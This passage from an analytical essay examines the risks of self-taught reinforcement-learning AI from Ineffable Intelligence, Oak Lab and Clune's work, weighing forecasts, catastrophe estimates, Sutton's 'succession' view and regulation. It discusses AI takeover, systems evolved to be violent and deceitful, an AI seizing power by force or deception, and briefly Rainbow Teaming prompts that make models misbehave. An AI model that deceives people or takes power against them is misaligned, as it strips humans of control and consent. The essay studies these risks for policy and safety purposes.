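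A system learning to write software or break into computers could practise at electronic speed, so the natural brake that Silver and Sutton expect from slow physical experiments would not hold it back. Training in simulations would also weaken the brake if the skills carried over to the real world. Clune expects an AI trained entirely in virtual worlds to learn quickly in ours. Sutton and Javed, who distrust simulators built by people, told Sequoia Capital that an agent should learn from a simulator it builds itself and keeps correcting from experience. If they are right, the pace of real-world experience would limit their agents more than it would limit an AI trained entirely in virtual worlds.

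*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) considers four ways human-level AGI could lead to superintelligence: larger systems, new methods, big groups of AIs working together, and AI that improves itself. It discusses possible bottlenecks on each, and suggests that the idea of one sudden transformation may be wrong. Byrnes could accept those bottlenecks for LLMs and still deny that they apply to a more efficient kind of AI.

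### Forecasts for Ineffable Intelligence

FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?* gives November 2027 as the median date for Ineffable Intelligence's first public paper, demonstration or other result, with an 80% chance of it coming between April 2027 and September 2029. It forecasts that the first headline result is most likely to be in games or simulated environments (51%), followed by mathematics (15%), software agents (5%) and robotics (2%), and gives a 22% chance of no result by the end of 2028. The median date for a model that competes with the best is March 2034, which the forecaster took to mean that the company had no chance of being relevant.

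That conclusion assumes gradual progress. A program that plays new games brilliantly in 2027 would resemble AlphaZero far more than an AGI, but Byrnes expects a self-taught system to look like that shortly before it becomes superintelligent. FutureSearch's median dates put more than six years between the first result and a competitive model, while Byrnes expects two years or less.

FutureSearch expects a long wait partly because the company's training cluster only started running in June 2026 and new training environments take a year or two to mature. Silver also tends to prefer one big reveal to regular updates. A long silence would therefore be poor evidence that the company is making no progress. Kahn reports that the company's head of reinforcement learning, Junhyuk Oh, was one of the first researchers to use AI to discover new RL algorithms, so the company may speed up its progress by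 automating some of its own research.

LLMs still have a large head start. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a group of experts who expect larger versions of today's systems, helped by AI-assisted research, to reach AGI as early as the late 2020s or early 2030s. Another group thinks AGI is plausible within a few decades but will also need new ideas. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if current trends continue, though they also might not.

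A 5% chance that the self-taught route reaches AGI first is reasonable for someone who expects LLMs to get there, but far too low for someone who agrees with Byrnes that they never will. In 2025 he expected the new kind of AI in "probably 5 to 25 years", and he considers even a 50% estimate of the chance of catastrophe wildly optimistic. On his view, brain-like systems that learn from scratch are the most dangerous in the first two senses.

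### Clune's case for building it anyway

In his 2019 paper, Clune called research on AI-generating algorithms "more dangerous" than building AI by hand. In his view, someone might combine the right ingredients with enough computing power and create a mind overnight while they slept. He thought this unlikely to happen soon and expected signs of progress first, but he didn't rule out a sudden jump.

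He also worried about the AGI's values. An algorithm that imitated the violent competition of natural selection might produce AGI faster, but the winners could be violent and deceitful because those traits had helped them survive. Developers might be tempted to use it anyway, or might create such conditions without realising it. And if simulated agents can feel pain, the process could cause enormous suffering, as evolution did in animals, even if the final system turned out to be safe.

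Clune gave three reasons for publishing. He argued that new technology usually does more good than harm, though he accepted that AI might be an exception, and that people can prepare better for a danger they know about. He also found it hard to imagine that nobody would take this path if it is the fastest one to AGI.

He has since cofounded Recursive Superintelligence to work on self-improving AI. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* (2026), he argues that superintelligence could cure diseases and relieve poverty, and that these benefits outweigh the risks. He still believes that someone will inevitably build self-improving AI, and concludes that people who care about safety should be among those who build it. He adds that the same methods can improve safety. Rainbow Teaming, for example, automatically generates varied prompts that make a model misbehave, so that developers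 can fix the weaknesses.

The argument from inevitability depends on whether a careful developer replaces a careless one or joins it. In the invented example, the self-taught route contributes 3 points of risk. Suppose a careful company would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 60% to 40% if it got there first. If it takes over three of the other companies' five percentage points of chance of winning, the route's contribution falls to 2.4 points (3 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.6). If instead its money, talent and published results make the whole route more likely to succeed, so that it has a 5% chance of winning and the others still have 3%, the contribution rises to 3.8 points (5 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.6). The LLM route's contribution would fall by only about 0.15 points.

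Clune's own account suggests that he has made the route more likely to succeed. He wrote in 2019 that very few scientists were working on his approach, and urged the AI field to move a substantial share of its investment there. When so few people work on an approach, one prominent researcher can have a large effect on how soon it succeeds. Even if someone will eventually build a technology, a ten-year delay could be valuable if people used the time to make it safer.

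His argument is stronger for safety research than for building the system. Somebody has to understand AI-generating algorithms well enough to find out how they fail, and their designers are in a good position to do that. But Rainbow Teaming and his other examples of safety work involve existing models. Such work would be less useful against a system that became dangerous during its first successful training run.

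### Sutton's view of succession

Sutton starts from a different idea of what would count as a catastrophe. He told Patel in an interview that AI or technologically enhanced humans will inevitably succeed today's humans, and gave four reasons:

1. Humanity has no single government or shared view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
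4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton encourages people to see the creation of AI as an achievement. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas people can understand and change the minds they design. He regards this shift from copying to design as one of the great transitions in the history of the universe, and says people can choose to see AIs as their offspring or as strangers.

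Patel accepted all four steps of the argument but did not find it reassuring. He said that if the next generation of humans were going to be Nazis, people would worry about handing over power to them, even though they were human. He also said that someone who wanted change in tsarist Russia should still have asked what kind of change the Bolsheviks wanted. Parents who don't plan their children's careers still try to teach them to be honest and refuse to do harm.

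Sutton replied that most people already have little control over governments or nuclear weapons, and that he is open to change because he thinks the world is in a bad state. He warned against feeling entitled to decide the future and doubted that people could agree on universal values. But he also said that change should be voluntary, not imposed.

An AI that took power by force or deception would break that condition, so even someone who welcomes succession needs a way to build AIs that ask for consent. The four steps don't supply one, since they cover only who will have power, not how it will be used. In the Sequoia interview, Sutton rejected the idea that success for his company would make humans irrelevant, and said the world would become more interesting for them.

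His view can still change the estimate of danger. If all the catastrophes in the invented example are AI takeovers, and someone regards half of them as acceptable successions, the self-taught route would contribute 1.5 points of risk instead of 3. But few of the people who would lose power have agreed to leave those takeovers out of the count.

Byrnes argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that Sutton seems to see only two options: build superintelligence as fast as possible, even if that might cause human extinction, or prevent it forever through a global dictatorship. Byrnes thinks Sutton considers the dictatorship worse, not that he wants humans to die out. People could instead try to build a superintelligence that cares about them.

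### Whether criticism of LLMs makes things worse

Campaigners who want to slow AI down mostly talk about LLMs. Byrnes fears this helps the researchers he worries about most, because they can agree that LLMs are bad and present their own work as the safer alternative. He says nearly everyone he can think of who is trying to develop a more powerful successor to LLMs describes the work in safety terms, such as "controllability" or "robustness". He believes most of them are sincere.

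There are some signs of this with Ineffable Intelligence. Ravi Mhatre, one of its investors, believes learning less from human behaviour may help with alignment. But there is little evidence that criticism of LLMs has moved much money or talent. Investors have plenty of other reasons to back Silver, including his record and the hope of discoveries that LLMs can't make.

Byrnes acknowledges that campaigners also have a practical reason to talk about LLMs. People warned about AGI in general terms for decades, but hardly anyone listened until they could try AI systems themselves. A campaign could use LLMs as its example and still ask for rules that apply to any system with dangerous abilities. But a critic who attacks LLMs for imitating people should explain why a system that doesn't imitate anyone would behave better.

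### Settling the reward problem first

Byrnes wants researchers to solve alignment while self-taught systems still look irrelevant. If these systems improve as fast as he expects, it would be too late to begin once they are impressive. He also thinks developers couldn't rely on the systems to do the alignment research, because by the time a system was good enough to help, turning it into a superintelligence would be much easier than making it safe.

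Byrnes urges Silver to take the problem as seriously as he would the invention of a very cheap way to enrich uranium. Other people could check the reward function Byrnes has asked for even if they didn't know the company's learning algorithm. He accepts that a good plan would not be enough, because developers under competitive pressure might ignore it or carry it out badly.

The problem may be impossible to settle completely on paper. Some failures will probably appear only when people train real agents, and small agents may not reveal what larger ones would do. This is a good reason to experiment on weak systems in closed environments, but it doesn't justify training the most capable system possible before a reward function has survived serious criticism.

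Waiting does harm, as Clune points out, because people are dying of diseases that AI might cure. Suppose two years of work on rewards would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 60% to 50%. The chance of a good outcome would rise from 40% to 50%, so waiting would be worthwhile unless the delay removed more than a fifth of the benefits. Counting the harm of the catastrophe would strengthen the case for waiting. LLM-based systems could also provide some of the benefits in the meantime.

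### What follows for laboratories, funders and governments

The practical advice differs more than the arguments might suggest:

| View | Laboratories | Funders | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone will build it, so careful people should | Build it, with safety research from the start | Back careful teams that replace careless ones | Prepare for its arrival |
| Succession by AI can be good | Build agents that respect consent | Support long-term research on independent agents | Protect people's right to refuse changes |
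| Criticism of LLMs helps a riskier route | Don't present "not an LLM" as a safety feature | Ask for evidence that the alternative is safer | Write rules about abilities, not about LLMs |
| The reward problem comes first | Publish the reward function and invite attacks on it | Make large training runs conditional on that review | Pay for independent research on rewards |

If Byrnes is right about speed, a laboratory that found the new method would also have to keep it secret. It could then use its lead over competitors to test the system slowly, though he thinks this would gain it months at best. Secrecy would make outside checks harder, so the laboratory would need to let in trusted reviewers without publishing the algorithm.

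The British state is already one of Ineffable Intelligence's funders. In April 2026, the government announced in *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* that its Sovereign AI Fund was investing in the company, but it didn't disclose the amount. The fund has £500 million and usually invests £1 million to £10 million at a time, according to Sovereign AI's *Backing British AI Startups*. The state-owned British Business Bank invested another $20 million. FutureSearch attributes that $20 million to the fund, but the bank describes the fund's money as additional to its own.

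Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said the investment would help make Britain "an AI maker", not just an AI taker. Ministers talked about breakthroughs in science, medicine and engineering. They didn't mention any safety conditions in the announcement, though a private agreement could contain some.

The bank's $20 million is less than 2% of the $1.1 billion the company raised, so it probably buys little influence. The state has more to offer in other ways. Sovereign AI (2026) says it is supporting start-ups, including Ineffable, with visas and access to the country's largest AI supercomputers. The fund advertises up to a million hours of processor time, which would be enough for about 300 attempts to train a human-level system if Byrnes's guess of ten processors for two weeks were right. In return for this support, the government could reasonably ask to see the reward function and the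 results of safety tests.

The British government also has a conflict of interest, because it would profit from a company that it may have to regulate. FutureSearch estimates a 94% chance that Ineffable will still have its headquarters in Britain at the end of 2027, so the government will probably be the one that has to decide.

### Whether rules written for LLMs would apply

Some rules depend on the amount of computing power used in training. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ineffable plans to train on a large cluster and might well exceed that threshold, although regulators would have to decide whether to count the computation that runs its simulated worlds. The kind of system Byrnes expects would use about 1/500 of the threshold amount. The European Commission can also designate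 models below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, but it would first have to know about them.

Oak Lab, which hopes to reach its 20-watt target within five to ten years, could pose the same problem. Sutton calculates that the same trillion-parameter mind would need about 2,000 watts on today's hardware, roughly as much as an electric kettle. Oak Lab also wants to start with a very small team. An inspector who looks only for giant data centres could miss the company even if it falls well short of its target.

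Other rules apply when a company releases a model. Byrnes doubts that developers would release the new kind of AI before it became superintelligent, since they would have little need for revenue and strong reasons to keep improving it. If he is right, rules would have to apply during training. Regulators would also have to repeat any tests for as long as the system kept learning.

Regulators would also have to ask for different information. OpenAI's public summary of GPT-6 Astra's training data gives outsiders some idea of what shaped the model. The same document for a system trained without human data would be almost empty. Regulators would learn more from a description of its reward function, its training environments and the behaviour its developers selected for.

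Byrnes thinks it would be nearly impossible to regulate researchers who experiment with small models and publish their ideas online, and that knowing where the big data centres are would help only a little. If he is right that such a system would need little computing power, better rules would still miss most of the people who could build one. If the commenter is right that it will first work on a huge cluster, rules that cover any powerful AI would have a good chance of catching it.

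Governments don't know which of them is right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that a policy designed for fast progress with current methods may come too early if AGI needs new ideas, while waiting for certainty could leave people unprepared. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 473* that RAND, an American research organisation, advises the US to keep its options open. RAND recommends better knowledge of the most advanced systems at home and abroad, technology for verifying international agreements, and emergency plans. Most of these measures would be useful whichever route succeeds, provided that officials also look for systems trained without any human text.
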